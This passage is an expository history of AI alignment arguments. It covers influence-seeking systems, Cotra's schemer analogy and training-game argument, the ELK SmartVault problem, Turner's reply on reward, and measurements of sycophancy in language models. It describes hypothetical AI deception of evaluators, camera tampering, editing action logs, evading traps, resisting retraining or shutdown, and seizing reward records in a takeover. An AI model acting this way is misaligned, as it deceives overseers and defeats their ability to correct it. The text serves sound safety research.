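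He didn't know how often this would happen. Influence-seekers might be common, because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the goal developers intend is very specific. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If a sophisticated system still had a slightly wrong idea of the goal, though, training could raise its score either by correcting that idea or by making it seek influence a little more. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

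A toy calculation shows why good test results might be misleading. It starts with 99 well-meaning but imperfect systems and one influence-seeker that never makes a mistake during testing. If each round of tests removes a fifth of the imperfect systems, the influence-seeker makes up 9% of the remaining systems after ten rounds, 47% after twenty and 89% after thirty. Real training mostly adjusts systems instead of discarding them, so the well-meaning ones could learn from their mistakes. The calculation also assumes that an influence-seeker is already present, which is the part of Christiano's story with the least evidence.

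Catching influence-seeking AI systems requires what Christiano called an epistemic advantage, which means knowing or noticing things that the systems can't anticipate. If they are smarter than people, other AI systems have to do the checking, and training could make those systems seek influence too.

In his story the influence-seekers stay useful until so much depends on them that people could not recover if many of them failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might bring that moment. The systems would then have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

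Richard Ngo questioned this step. He wrote that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose, so they should want to prevent a catastrophe. All the world's leaders could in principle launch coups on the same day, he argued, but nobody expects them to. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong agreement among themselves. Ngo still thought much depended on how easily the systems could coordinate. He thought this would be hard if each had about as much power as a company and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

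Some readers thought Christiano was describing machines that are good at persuading people. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that an article on the news site Vox had made this mistake, and that the essay's wording had encouraged it. Christiano agreed that "influence" might have been the wrong word, since he had meant it to include control of the military.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

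Ajeya Cotra wrote *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) for readers who knew nothing of these debates. It appeared on the blog of her colleague Holden Karnofsky, who had recommended the 2016 list of concrete problems. Cotra asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no references or CVs and can only interview the candidates or give them trial work.

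Some candidates are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Others are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

The child can ask each candidate for a business plan, but will choose the one that sounds best to an eight-year-old. The child can look for an adult who makes the decisions a child would, but that adult would either ruin the company or be pretending. Or the child can let each candidate run the company for a while and see who delivers the best results, but cannot tell which results are real. In the analogy, the child is the human evaluator, the hiring process is training, and the candidates are the models that training might find.

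Cotra's argument depends on evaluators judging only outward behaviour, models being much more capable than the evaluators, and more than one motive leading to good behaviour in training. She used an invented object, the "thneeb", to show that training may not produce the motive people expect. People shown pictures of several red thneebs of one shape expect another thneeb to have that shape. A neural network trained on the same pictures will usually identify thneebs by colour. Both rules fit every example, so training does not correct the network for learning the wrong one.

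| Type of model | What it pursues | While people control it | After they lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | What people actually want | Does its honest best | Does its honest best |
| Sycophant | People's approval | Does whatever looks best to them | Keeps things looking good |
| Schemer | A goal of its own | Does whatever looks best to them | Openly pursues its own goal |

Cotra used "sycophant" in a more drastic sense than researchers did soon afterwards, when they began to measure sycophancy in chatbots. Her sycophant single-mindedly pursues approval, whereas a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief may have no such aim. As a financial adviser, Cotra's sycophant might put clients' money into Ponzi schemes because the reported returns are excellent. As a biotechnology system, it might secretly release a pathogen it already understands so that it can quickly supply the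 cure. It might also tamper with the cameras people use to check on it.

Her schemer develops differently. In her example, developers train a model to design drugs, and early in training a better grasp of physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs. The model comes to pursue that understanding for its own sake. Later it learns enough about the world to recognise that it is a model in training, which Cotra called situational awareness. It works out that people wanted it to care about drugs and would alter its goal if they found out. It therefore designs drugs as well as it can until it is out of their control, then turns to physics. This model resembles Christiano's influence-seeker, and Cotra added an account of how ordinary training might produce one.

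She gave significant weight to the pessimistic side, but called her own view "fairly unstable" and did not claim that this outcome was certain. She described optimists as thinking that advanced models might act out of habit or work like tools, with no long-term goals, and that the analogy treated models too much like people. In her account, optimists also tended to think that honest helpfulness was among the easiest things for training to find.

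The analogy also omits that developers watch a model from the start of its training, whereas the child meets the candidates as adults. Developers might notice a bad tendency while the model is still too weak to hide it. That would help if the goals developed early and visibly, but in the drug example they develop early and look like a welcome interest in chemistry.

### The SmartVault

In December 2021 Christiano, now at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), worked with Cotra and his ARC colleague Mark Xu to turn the fooled camera into a precise technical problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its controls are too complicated for people, so an AI system operates them. As in the benchmark, a model predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, people judge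 the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good.

A plan might keep thieves out, but it might also let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera keep showing the diamond after it is gone. Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible for the owner to add cameras that watch each other. But they doubted that this would be enough, as Taylor and colleagues had with the fake sandwich, and they thought it dangerous to rely on outguessing a machine that is searching for ways past the sensors.

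As an alternative, they proposed adding a part called the reporter, which would use the prediction model's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Their reasoning was that if a plan involves tampering with the camera, the model can predict the resulting video correctly only if it somehow represents the tampering, so it already contains the information the owner lacks.

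People would train the reporter on simple cases where they were sure of the answer, and hope that it stayed honest in harder ones. But two quite different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts the prediction model's conclusions into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens in the vault | Is the diamond still there? Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it for training? |
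|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | Yes |
| The thief tampers with the camera clumsily | No | No | Yes |
| The thief tampers in a way that nobody could notice | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where people have no reliable answers to train on. Mistakes in the training labels make this problem worse, because training would then favour the reporter that repeats what people believe. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 videos, the human simulator copies their mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator matches 99.5%.

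Christiano and colleagues searched for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then supplies the correct labels. This catches a reporter that imitates the people watching, but not one that imitates a more careful person who would have thought of the same trick. Another proposal uses AI assistants, trained for instance by debate, to teach people what the system knows. Even if debate worked perfectly, they argued, training a system to explain everything it has learned might take far more resources than training it to predict well. Similarly, they suggested, a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, might predict a protein's shape with far fewer resources than any system that could also explain it.

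Later proposals had similar problems. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the prediction model's internal state changes, since a human simulator responds only to the video. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit what the camera shows.

The breaker can defeat a method with a single conceivable case, however unlikely. The failures therefore show that nobody had found a method guaranteed to avoid a human simulator, not that a real reporter would turn out to be one. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress within a year. The problem also assumes that the model knows better than its answer. If a chatbot has only a vague association with the date of the bridge, an honest reporter could reveal that the date is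 a guess but couldn't supply the right one.

### Would people notice in time?

Many people who accepted that systems would fool their evaluators still expected them to do it badly at first. They thought the failures would be small and visible, and that developers would correct them and learn methods that would also work on stronger systems. The robot hand had followed roughly this pattern. Cotra listed this expectation among the main reasons for optimism. Pessimists, in her account, answered that only a couple of years might pass between the first true schemers and systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future.

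Christiano agreed with much of the objection. He expected people to recognise the early problems and improve their measures. When Shulman asked why systems that optimise for good-looking video wouldn't take over the cameras, as the 2018 argument had predicted, Christiano replied that most routes to this would leave hints that a weaker AI could spot, so the system would get a low reward. He thought this check would eventually fail, but quite late. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

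He replied that the corrections would stop working. As AI systems become more complex, people find it too hard to work out what has gone wrong, so they hand that job too to systems trained on measurable results. Giving more power to systems that seem trustworthy also rewards seeming trustworthy. And if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to do something expensive.

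People might also find that they can't go back. Christiano told Filan in December 2021 that a society which has given most of its thinking to AI has no equally efficient alternative, so anyone who opts out falls behind. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, the systems may be able to stop them from changing it. He compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything and who can't find out who is responsible. His best guess was that AI would need only one to five years to go from doubling people's productivity to making human labour obsolete, which would leave little time to correct mistakes by trial and error.

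If early success at fixing problems isn't reassuring, as the reply holds, it is hard to say which observation would count against Christiano's view. A more useful test would be to correct a system that has been fooling people and see how its behaviour changes. Cotra wrote that when evaluators notice such behaviour and rate it badly, models might become more honest or might just "learn to cover their tracks better". In 2021 neither she nor Christiano had an experiment that could distinguish these outcomes.

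## The training-game argument of 2022

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra explained why she expected a system punished for fooling its evaluators to learn to hide the deception better. She concluded that this kind of training would probably end with AI systems taking control from people.

She made that conclusion depend on three assumptions:

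- AI companies keep training the most powerful models they can, and don't stop before the models could defeat all of humanity. She called this racing forward.
- A method that she named human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) keeps working as models grow, until they can do frontier research on their own.
- Companies work hard to make models behave well from day to day, but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She called this the naive safety effort.

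She thought that if all three hold, a takeover is more likely than not. She found the assumption about HFDT plausible but did not claim that the other two were true. Conversations about takeover often became arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to work out first what would happen if nobody did anything special. If companies are more careful than she assumed, her prediction no longer applies, but this does not affect her argument about the training method.

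### Magma and Alex

In her story, an imaginary company called Magma wants a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a desk. Alex sees an image of a computer screen and chooses the next keystroke. Magma first trains it to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data, then to imitate people at work, and finally uses reinforcement learning on a broad mixture of tasks.

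Alex's rewards depend on both measured results and human judgment. When it writes software, it gets more reward if the code runs efficiently, has few bugs and seems well written to human reviewers. When it answers a question, it gets reward if evaluators believe the answer is truthful and helpful. When it gives business advice, the reward depends partly on how promising the advice sounds and partly on how well it works when people try it. Evaluators sometimes defer to a score, as a manager relies on sales figures, but people still decide which scores count.

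HFDT needed no new technique in 2022. Cotra thought a team with enough money, computing power and human labour could have started at once, and that this made HFDT the most straightforward route to an AI system that could transform the world. Her definition excludes training that gives feedback on a model's internal computations, as well as strong forms of debate and similar schemes that would reliably let supervision keep up with the model.

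The story has a sharp break between the laboratory, where Alex has no internet access, and deployment, when Magma connects a huge number of copies to the outside world. Cotra thought it more likely that progress would be slower, that different models would specialise, and that companies would keep training models after releasing them. She used the simpler version because it was easier to explain and she thought the main conclusions would carry over.

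### What Alex would know about its training

The robot hand of 2017 learned to hover in front of the camera without knowing there was a camera. Alex would have the situational awareness that Cotra had described in 2021, so it would know that it was in training, who was rewarding it, and how.

Cotra treated a system's awareness of its own situation as a matter of degree. Computer-controlled characters in a video game have none. GPT-3 could state that OpenAI had trained it, but it was poor at predicting text about its own design, so Cotra thought its knowledge superficial. A laboratory mouse may grasp that people control its surroundings, but it has no notion of an experiment. A dog can work out that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren make similar but cleverer guesses about their teachers. She expected Alex, her hypothetical AI, to resemble a literature student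 who knows exactly how the professor's politics affect the marks, and probably to know more about its position than the student does.

Cotra expected Alex to understand its own training for fairly mundane reasons. Many of Alex's tasks would involve people, and their ratings would carry information about what they notice, believe and like. Magma would tell Alex that it is a machine learning model, because an assistant that knows this is more useful. Magma would also want Alex to do machine learning research, which requires understanding reward signals and the websites where evaluators enter their scores. Alex could also read what people have published about these subjects. She thought facts such as "I'm in a training process designed by humans" would be about as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall. Hiding them would mean withholding so much information that Alex would lose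 much of its commercial value.

Situational awareness matters to the argument because it lets a model distinguish what people want from what they will reward. It isn't harmful by itself, and a model that understands its evaluators could use that knowledge to serve them better.

### Where honesty earns less

Cotra argued that HFDT would push Alex towards "playing the training game". That means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the trainers, while knowingly going against their intent wherever that earns more reward.

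Her clearest example is a version of Alex that the Catholic Church trains in the 1400s. If this Alex discovers that the Earth goes round the Sun, or that species evolved, it will get more reward by lying about the discovery or at least playing it down. She suggested imagining the same model trained by slave owners or by people who deny climate change. She thought that anyone training an AI system today probably has mistaken beliefs of this kind too, though they can't say which ones.

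Alex could also mislead people without stating anything false. A barista who acts more charming earns more in tips, and Alex could likewise seem kinder, more hardworking or closer to the evaluator's politics than it is. It could also exploit the fact that people give too little weight to certain harms, such as rare disasters or small harms spread over many people. For example, it might make Magma's supply chain run more smoothly every day while leaving it more likely to collapse in an unusual crisis.

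In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra added cruder possibilities. Alex might edit the record of its actions before evaluators see it, alter their website so that a thumbs-down registers as a thumbs-up, or, in return for better scores, offer an employee ideas that would get them promoted. She was unsure how often Alex would try any of this in the laboratory, because people who caught it would be alarmed and punish it heavily.

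Dishonesty could earn only slightly more reward than honesty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alex trains on 1,000 tasks. On 970 of them the evaluators judge correctly, so the honest answer earns the full reward of 1. On the other 30 they share a mistaken belief, so the honest answer earns 0.4 and the answer that flatters the belief earns 1. A model that is always honest averages 0.982, and one that plays the training game averages 1. The second model still answers honestly on 970 tasks, so a developer who reviewed a random sample of its work would probably be pleased.

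### Six fixes

Magma would respond to dishonesty that it could see. Cotra considered six remedies that developers already used or could easily adopt, and argued that each would make Alex behave better without giving it a reason to stop playing the training game.

Magma could use better-informed evaluators. For example, people who know the Earth is round could rate the answers Alex gives to people who think it is flat. Magma could repeat this step, with twelve-year-olds checking the answers given to nine-year-olds, and fifteen-year-olds checking the answers given to twelve-year-olds. Alex might conclude that someone better informed is always watching, and that honesty is safest. But Magma eventually runs out of better-informed people, and Alex can work out roughly who the best available evaluators are and always behave as if they were rating it. In the Church's case, these would be the best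 scholars it approved of, so Alex would still say that the Sun goes round the Earth.

Magma could try better instructions, such as telling Alex to act as a very wise and ethical person would after long thought. GPT-3 answered more accurately when a prompt told it to act as a wise adviser. But if Alex understands its evaluators, it will act as they imagine such a person would, because their opinion still determines its reward.

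Magma could make Alex justify its answers, as Leike and colleagues had suggested in 2018. Cotra expected this to work much less well in policy, economics or parts of biology than in mathematics, because smart people often find bad arguments persuasive. Evaluators can also be wrong about what counts as a good argument. The Church, for example, would have wanted support from scripture. *Appendices* also mentions debate, which Cotra thought unproven because the only systematic study she knew of, which used human debaters, had found that dishonest debaters often had a way to win.

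Cotra considered whether more varied training would help. The mistake in her thneeb example had happened in a real experiment, where an agent that had learned to collect a yellow gem in a maze went after yellow objects instead of gems. Training with gems of many colours would probably have taught it the right lesson. Similarly, Magma could use evaluators with many different biases, or let a Republican rate what Alex says to a Democrat, in the hope that the biases cancel out. Cotra agreed that Alex would then be less sure of its audience and might manipulate less. But it could look for clues about who was rating it, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Variety could even make the problem worse. In a narrow set of tasks, Alex can get by on simple habits, which might include being honest, but in a broad and tricky set it does better by working out each time what will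 earn the most reward.

Magma could set traps like the trip wires suggested in 2016, such as a fake chance to hack the evaluators' website, and punish Alex for falling for them. This would make Alex warier, even in some cases where the chance was real. But people can only set traps they can think of. If Alex finds a security flaw using knowledge of computer hardware that it is confident no engineer has, it can be fairly sure the flaw isn't a trap.

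If Magma discovers that Alex earned a reward dishonestly, it could replace the reward with a large penalty. Cotra expected Alex to learn that only the final, corrected reward counts, and to avoid only the tricks that people might later uncover.

In the invented example, honesty earns 0.4 on each of the 30 tasks where evaluators are mistaken. Dishonesty earns 1 if undiscovered and −5 if discovered, so it averages 1 − 6p, where p is the chance of discovery. That is more than honesty earns whenever p is below 10%. If Magma makes the penalty ten times as large, at −50, dishonesty earns more only when p is below about 1.2%. Alex then cheats much less, but Magma is much less likely to discover the cheating that remains.

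The fixes do help in this calculation. If every task carried at least a 1.2% chance of discovery, the larger penalty would make honesty the best policy on all of them. Cotra accepted in principle that honesty would get as much reward as playing the training game, but no more, if Magma removed every situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would get more. But she thought this would take unusually clever methods or extraordinary care, because Alex would know things its trainers didn't.

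She expected the same six fixes to eliminate "the great majority" of safety problems unrelated to takeover, a forecast that is easier to check than the rest of the argument. Her examples were prejudiced speech, encouraging addictive behaviour, extremism or self-harm in users, and damaging mistakes such as deleting a whole codebase. Companies had strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, and people could recognise and test for them. The success she expected worried her, because a company that cared about safety in general might see its model behaving well and feel that releasing it was responsible.

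The forecast is separate from the argument about takeover. If everyday harms persist, companies are less likely to be lulled in the way she feared. Persistent harms would suggest that the fixes are weaker than she supposed, or that companies don't apply them hard enough, but they would not show that training rewards honesty.

### From a few profitable lies to a general strategy

So far the argument shows that some dishonest answers get more reward than honest ones, but not that a model will learn to look for such answers. It could instead pick up a few separate bad habits, or a few dozen, and otherwise do as people ask.

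Suppose Alex has picked up habits that cover 25 of the 30 tasks with mistaken evaluators, without thinking about evaluators. Its average is then 0.997. Switching to the full training game would add only 0.003. If thinking about evaluators made Alex misjudge even one task in a hundred and lose 0.6 each time, that would subtract 0.006, more than the gain. Whether training favours playing the full game depends on how many lies that would raise the score the habits miss, and on how well the model can predict people. Both should shift in favour of the full game as tasks become more varied and models more capable, which is the case Cotra had in mind. Her argument gives much less reason to expect weaker models to play it.

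In a long comment on her essay, someone who thought her argument more than 40% likely to be correct in practice raised a related objection. The commenter pointed out that most of what people want never conflicts with reward. No evaluator gives high marks for torturing kittens, hurting people or making the evaluators unhappy. A model could learn these simple, consistent lessons early and add a few tricks for the cases where feedback goes wrong. Once it could reliably please people, the pressure to care about reward itself would be very weak and come mostly from rare accidents.

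She disagreed about how rare the conflicts are. She replied that in basically every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than forthright, for instance by playing down a small flaw in its work. When a wish to help conflicts with a motive that tracks the final reward, training reinforces the latter. The commenter found this convincing but still wondered whether such a motive would take over or just exist alongside the others. That question seems right to leave open, because constant small pressure is a reason to expect some reasoning about reward but a weaker reason to expect the reward motive to displace all the others.

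Others thought training might favour honesty even where it gets slightly less reward. One suggested reason was that saying what you believe is simpler than keeping one set of beliefs and presenting another, and people do find elaborate lies tiring. According to *Appendices*, Cotra thought this could matter if honesty got nearly as much reward as lying, but she expected the gap to be too large. When the reward for lying is large enough, people manage it, as undercover agents do. The gap in the invented example is 0.018, and it is hard to say whether she would consider that small enough for simplicity to matter.

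Another suggestion was that Alex would learn early, while it was still bad at cheating, that clever tricks are wrong, much as children learn not to steal and mostly don't steal as adults. Cotra doubted that this lesson would last when so many others, such as "be curious", would also have earned reward. She also thought the comparison with a child was wrong, because Alex would have read a great deal before reinforcement learning started, including papers about reward, and might begin pursuing reward almost at once.

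Some researchers also pointed out that neural networks keep generalising better than theory predicts. Cotra replied that "better" here means scoring well in new situations, and her concern was that a model could score well without doing what people want.

Cotra said she would change her mind if researchers could show that a model recognises red objects, reward it for approaching them, correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead, and repeat this kind of result across many subjects. That would show that people understand how training leads models to do something other than maximise reward, and could perhaps count on it to lead them towards honesty. This is a demanding test that puts the burden of proof on the optimists. Cotra defended it by saying that the models of 2022 lacked the planning ability and situational awareness to play the training game, so experiments on them could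 provide little evidence either way. She compared such experiments to aliens studying mice to find out whether human visitors will be dangerous.

One reader found this infuriating, writing that machine learning is an experimental field and that, under this theory, people could learn little from experiments until it was too late. The complaint was a fair description of 2022, but it became less fair once researchers could test models that knew something about their own training.

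### Whether a model would want reward

A week after her essay appeared, Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argued against the common assumption that a system trained with rewards will come to want reward. Many readers thought arguments like hers depended on this assumption. Turner, who had written his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, thought he had made this mistake himself.

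In his account, reward is a signal that changes the network so that whatever computations led to it become more likely to run again, rather than something a system receives and enjoys. He proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that run just before the reward are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no reason to seize it, because pressing the button would change the robot into something that cares about buttons, and then the rubbish wouldn't get picked up.

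Defenders of the usual view can answer that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner replied, as Christiano had argued about evolution in 2014, that selecting for something doesn't reliably produce creatures that pursue it. If the robot earns reward exactly when the bin fills up, training selects just as strongly for caring about the bin. Some reinforcement learning methods provably end up maximising reward, but the proofs assume that the learner tries everything. A real AI system won't, just as a person may never try cocaine and so isn't drawn to it by the reward it would produce.

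Turner was criticising the idea of a system that values reward for its own sake and would give up finishing the task to get it. Cotra had not committed herself to that idea. Asked about it under her essay, she said she was agnostic about what the model would value. She claimed only that a model able to work out what earns the most reward will get more reward by doing so, and that training will reinforce this behaviour whether the model cares about reward, paperclips or something else.

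That answer doesn't refute Turner's argument that training can only strengthen a thought that actually occurs, so a model that never reasons about reward won't be pushed towards doing so. Cotra's strongest reply is that a language model has read about maximising reward thousands of times before reinforcement learning begins, so the thought is likely to occur. In 2022 Turner noted that he hadn't yet analysed systems that start out as language models. In late 2025 he wrote that this had been a real gap and that he now thought reward-seeking more likely than before, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it on its own.

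In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his argument to a family of methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without building a model of the world to plan in. That family includes the algorithm OpenAI used for its early work on human feedback, so his objection does apply to the training this history is about. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a question posted on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. Ngo thought that Turner had a point but had stated it far too strongly, and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner believed.

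### Reward as a goal and as a means

Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann restated the worry for machine learning researchers in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which first appeared in August 2022 and later passed peer review for a major conference. They dropped the story about Magma and reviewed evidence from existing systems for each step. In their version, a model with situational awareness learns to exploit its evaluators' mistakes, taking into account whether they would notice. Separately, it may learn goals that people didn't intend and then seek power to pursue them. It can learn such goals because human ratings are faulty, or because it fixes on the feedback process itself or on something that merely happened to go along with reward in training. Their version is easier to defend than Cotra's partly because they claimed only that these things could happen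 if people made no substantial effort to prevent them.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy with Cotra, took up her phrase in his November 2023 report *Scheming AIs* and asked why a model would play the training game. Some models, much like the sycophant in Cotra's 2021 analogy, might want the reward itself. Others, like her schemer, might have a goal of their own and seek reward now so that nobody changes it. Carlsmith called models schemers if they play the training game to gain power. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if the model was sophisticated enough to scheme and had goals to scheme for.

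A schemer and a model that wants reward look the same while people are handing out the rewards, but they differ if evaluators openly offer a large reward for bad behaviour. The model that wants reward should take the offer if it believes it, which would reveal its motive. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because it wants to keep people's trust. Carlsmith thought schemers were the greater danger for this reason, and because a model that only cares about the reward for its current task has less reason to plan for a takeover.

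### From the training game to takeover

Cotra did not think that playing the training game was enough to make a model dangerous. Students, advertisers and politicians bend the truth to please the people who judge them, which does harm but doesn't threaten humanity. Her takeover argument depends on a change in circumstances, when Magma connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to the internet and sets them to work on research.

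The copies improve computer chips, earn money and make Alex more efficient, so Magma can run more copies, which do more research. Before long, the people watching are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can no longer judge particular decisions, so they reward Alex based on whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

In the laboratory, the best way to earn reward was to do good work and cheat occasionally. Cotra argued that once the copies of Alex were powerful enough, the best way would be to take over whatever determines the reward. They could seize the computers that store the scores, force people to enter high ones, or show people an entirely false picture of events. She stressed that Alex would be doing in a new setting exactly what it had learned to do in the laboratory, not malfunctioning.

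She thought a takeover was also likely if Alex wanted something else, because it could pursue any aim better if people couldn't retrain it or switch it off. She allowed that Alex might truly want to help people. But a straightforward helpful model would have received less reward in training, so any helpful model that remained would have played the training game as well as the others did. Wanting to help people is therefore only one of many aims that fit Alex's record. Critics answered that training favors this aim, since it rewards helpfulness more often and more consistently than almost anything else. She agreed that this made it more likely than a random goal, but not likely enough to rely on.

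Whether Alex would gain from a takeover depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Cotra describes reinforcement learning as training Alex to maximise reward up to the end of the current task. A model that cared about nothing later would gain from a takeover only if it could finish one before the task ended. The commenter who pointed to kittens suggested that a model might learn to discount the distant future much as people do, and so often prefer to keep its evaluators happy now.

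Cotra's reply drew on the last of the six fixes. If Magma revises past rewards whenever it learns something new, training favours models that care about the reward finally recorded. She saw some benefit in this, because such a model has to worry about careful audits later. But the model might also accept low ratings for a while if it expected to control the records eventually. Another reader added that the model might fear that rival AI systems would win without it and lower the ratings of its past work. Correcting old rewards therefore undermines the protection that short-sighted training is supposed to give. Farquhar and colleagues later built their method on that protection.

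The step from playing the training game to attempting a takeover is probably the weakest in Cotra's argument, because it requires several more conditions. Alex has to care about outcomes beyond its task, its copies have to cooperate, and an attempt has to look worth the risk. People also have to keep racing forward when they no longer understand what their systems are doing. Cotra expected that if Magma caught Alex trying too early, it would punish the attempt and so teach Alex to wait. But she assumed that response, and a company that took the attempt seriously could shut the system down, although she thought competition would make that costly.

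She wasn't sure of even the conditional claim. In March 2023 she told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that her estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI had fallen from its peak. The public had reacted to the new chatbots with more caution than she had expected, and she had found more research that might help than she had previously appreciated. These reasons bear on the assumptions about racing and naive safety efforts, but they don't suggest that human feedback rewards honesty.

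### Why safety researchers had worked on human feedback anyway

People who feared this outcome, Christiano above all, had done much to make human feedback work, and a reader asked why under the essay. The reply gave three reasons. Human feedback was better than the likely alternative, which was to train systems on fully automatic rewards and hope that they would become helpful once they were clever enough. Debate and recursive reward modelling build on human feedback, so researchers needed it to work before they could test either. And anyone with a supposedly safer method has to show that it beats a baseline, for which ordinary human feedback is the natural choice.

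The same reply advised researchers who cared about safety against spending much more time refining plain human feedback, and said most practitioners its writer had talked to agreed. Instead, it recommended work such as OpenAI's then recent project on models that criticise answers, which was a step towards debate.

Some readers rejected the defence, arguing that the work had mainly made AI systems more capable and had done almost nothing for safety. They were particularly suspicious of the 2020 summarisation research, which one of them thought had probably been bad for the world, although he wasn't confident. The reply was that its value lay in building skills and tools that laboratories would need later, and that outsiders shouldn't expect to find much of that in a paper.

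## Sycophancy measured in language models, 2022–2024

Cotra thought the models of 2022 were too weak to play the training game, so experiments on them could not settle her argument. Researchers could still test a smaller claim her argument relies on, that models trained to please people will tell them what they want to hear. In the basic test, they ask a model a question, ask it again with an added sentence about what the user believes, and compare the answers. The facts are the same both times, so any shift towards the user's view is due to the added sentence.

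In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use "sycophancy" to mean a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as by praising a weak poem because the user wrote it. They credit the term to Cotra's 2021 essay and a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic.

### Users who state an opinion

Ethan Perez and colleagues published the Anthropic paper *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* in December 2022. They used language models to write the tests. In the sycophancy tests, users introduce themselves in a way that reveals their views, then ask a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language technology. The questions have no correct answer, so the score is the share of answers that match the user's view.

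Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that Perez's team found larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, repeated the user's view more often. They write in one place that the team found human-feedback training increased sycophancy, and in another that it didn't reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. Casper and colleagues read the results in the second, weaker way, and added that it was unclear how much of the behaviour human feedback caused.

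Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind put the same questions to PaLM, a family of Google models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion-parameter model and the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. The researchers saw no obvious reason why larger models should agree more. In a footnote, they mention the possibility that larger models are better at working out which option a given user would pick.

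Wei and colleagues also tested versions of PaLM after instruction tuning, which is extra training on written tasks with known answers. Nobody rates the model's outputs in this training, yet it made the smallest model repeat users' views 26.0% more often. They suggested that the training data never taught the model to tell a user's opinions from a user's instructions. If so, a model can become sycophantic by treating opinions as instructions, even when no evaluator rewards it for agreeing.

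Political opinions are a weak test of sycophancy, since agreeing with someone on a matter of taste does little harm. So Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When asked only about a sum, all but the smallest of the instruction-tuned models rejected it nearly every time. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the sum, the models tended to switch and agree, so ignorance doesn't explain their answers.

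Wei and colleagues reduced this tendency with a little further training on made-up examples in which the user's opinion had no connection with whether a claim was true. The larger models then rejected nearly all the false sums whatever the professor thought, and all the models matched users' opinions on the original questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The smallest model, however, began agreeing with every false sum.

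But the method worked reliably only when the researchers first removed every claim that the model couldn't already judge correctly. Otherwise, the training examples would include users who were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the model, unable to tell which, might learn to answer at random. A chatbot with only a vague association for the date of the small-town bridge would not meet this condition.

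### Agreement before human feedback

Casper and colleagues noted that sycophancy also appears in pretrained language models, which have only learned to continue text. These models cannot have learned it from human ratings, because they have not yet been trained on any. Wei and colleagues' results for PaLM support this observation, because agreement with users also rose with model size before instruction tuning.

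OpenAI's base models behaved differently, according to a post on an AI safety forum titled *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*. On one of Anthropic's tests, where guessing would match the user half the time, davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%. A reader objected that the prompt ended awkwardly, and with a better ending the figures were 56.7% and 52.6%. Two OpenAI models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic.

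One proposed explanation is that the Anthropic models with "zero steps" of human-feedback training were not raw text predictors. Anthropic's training process at the time included a stage that trained a model to act as if it had just read fourteen conversations between a person and an always polite and helpful assistant. A model that imitates such an assistant might well agree with people. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and it wouldn't account for PaLM's sycophancy.

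The origin of agreeable answers matters less than it may seem, because human-feedback training acts on tendencies a model already has. The model could learn to give such answers by imitating human text, and training on human ratings could then make them more or less common.

### Five assistants and four tests

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, moved from multiple-choice questions to the kinds of tasks people give chatbots. They tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2, all of which had been trained with human feedback.

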